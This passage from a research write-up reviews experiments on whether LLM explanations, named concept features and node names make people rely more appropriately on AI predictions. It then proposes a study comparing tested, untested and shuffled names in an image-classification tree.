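The closest recent experiments with people tested whole explanations instead of names. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers.

| Answer | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation |
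|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not, which suggests that a visible flaw can make readers less likely to accept a fluent explanation.

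Links to sources worked better than explanations. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers that had no explanations, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. For a tree, the equivalent might be a link from each name to photographs that reached the node. Many readers would ignore these links, since 189 of the 308 people in the study never opened one.

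Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied a task closer to classification. They showed 320 people short tables of facts about a student or an adult, with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a course or the adult earned above a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

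The explanations did not make people more accurate, even though everyone learned the right answer after each decision. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 people were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 18 and 19 of 80 with the two persuasive styles, a drop that could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that written explanations did not help when the advice was wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a written explanation and 37.7% with one.

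These explanations give a paragraph of reasons for believing an answer, whereas a node name describes one step towards an answer in a few words. A name has less room to persuade, but it also gives the reader less to check. In both experiments, each explanation supported one particular answer, while a node keeps the same name for every picture that passes through it.

### Named features beside a prediction

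In other studies, people see short names for the features behind a prediction. These look more like the names on a path through the tree. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested models that first detect a few named features, such as "striped chest", and then predict a class from those features alone. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the second, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

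When the model was wrong about an email, people who also saw its features gave the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction. This suggests that names help people find errors, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow study did not replicate it. In that study, overall accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the prediction, and 82% with both the prediction and the features. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

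Some people could also correct the model's features and see how the prediction changed. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the features that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. About a third of these people never changed anything. The rest reached 86% accuracy, significantly more than people who saw only the prediction, but this may be because they were more motivated.

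People chose these features in advance, and the models learned them from labelled examples. The predictions also depended only on these features, whereas the tree does not use node names to route inputs. The benefits that Bogani and colleagues found may therefore not extend to untested names.

### An experiment with tested, untested and shuffled names

An experiment could separate the effect of a name's accuracy from the effect of having a name at all. Everyone would see the same tree, pictures and probabilities, and only the names would differ. For example, everyone might see the tree send a photograph of a duck on a lake to its vehicle side.

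| Version | First step shown for the duck |
|---|---|
| No names | group A |
| Untested name | vehicle |
| Tested name | vehicle or open water |
| Shuffled name | animal |

The untested names would come from a language model that had read only the class names. The tested names would be those that had predicted the routing of held-out examples and unseen classes better than their rivals. The shuffled names would be real names moved to other nodes. Each person should see only one version, so that one set of names doesn't affect how they read another.

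Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, have already tried something like the shuffled version, but with language models instead of people as judges. The judges estimated the size of the error in a forecast of household electricity use. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with one written for a different forecast. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. In another task, explanations reduced the share of tampered inputs that the judges recognised as unreliable from 30% to 15%.

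Shuffled names could also be worse than no names. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people who had trained with uninformative saliency maps were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who had trained with no explanation.

The experiment needs two tasks. In the first, people see clear pictures without the final class and say whether the prediction is right. The share of wrong predictions they reject must be compared with the share of right ones they reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A person who rejects 80% of wrong predictions and 60% of right ones is worse at telling them apart than a person who rejects 50% and 10%.

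In the second task, participants classify blurred pictures while seeing the path and the model's final class, and the experimenter counts how often they follow wrong predictions. Shuffling the names can produce a path such as "vehicle, cat", which participants would probably distrust because it contradicts itself. This task should therefore use only shuffled paths that fit the final class, such as "animal, wild, cat". If participants followed wrong predictions just as often with shuffled names as with tested ones, their agreement would be due to the presence of names rather than their accuracy.

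Asking people which names they like would not be enough to evaluate the names. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but those who received useful ones scored higher on later puzzles. People can also underrate good explanations. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained its judgments with similar images. They gave low ratings when the images misrepresented a person's position relative to the tracks. But they gave no higher ratings when the images showed a sensible range of actions than when the images all showed the same wrong action. People could similarly underrate a node name that is broad but accurate.

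To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, a study would need about 385 judgements of wrong predictions for each version. If each person sees two wrong predictions, that means at least 190 people per version.

People might do worse on the first task with tested names than with untested ones. A reader who sees "vehicle" beside a duck knows that the model has made a mistake. "Vehicle or open water" describes the node better, but it also fits the picture, so the mistake is harder to see. The better name should help people predict which new pictures the model will get wrong, such as a swan on a river. The experiment should include this prediction as a third task.

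A further version could print each name's test score beside it. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people judged a model's answers about pictures they could not see, using only its explanation. Adding a score for how well the explanation matched the picture and ruled out other answers raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. People who saw the real scores also judged more accurately than a group who saw random ones. A test of node names would need the same control, because a percentage beside a name could impress readers even if it meant nothing.
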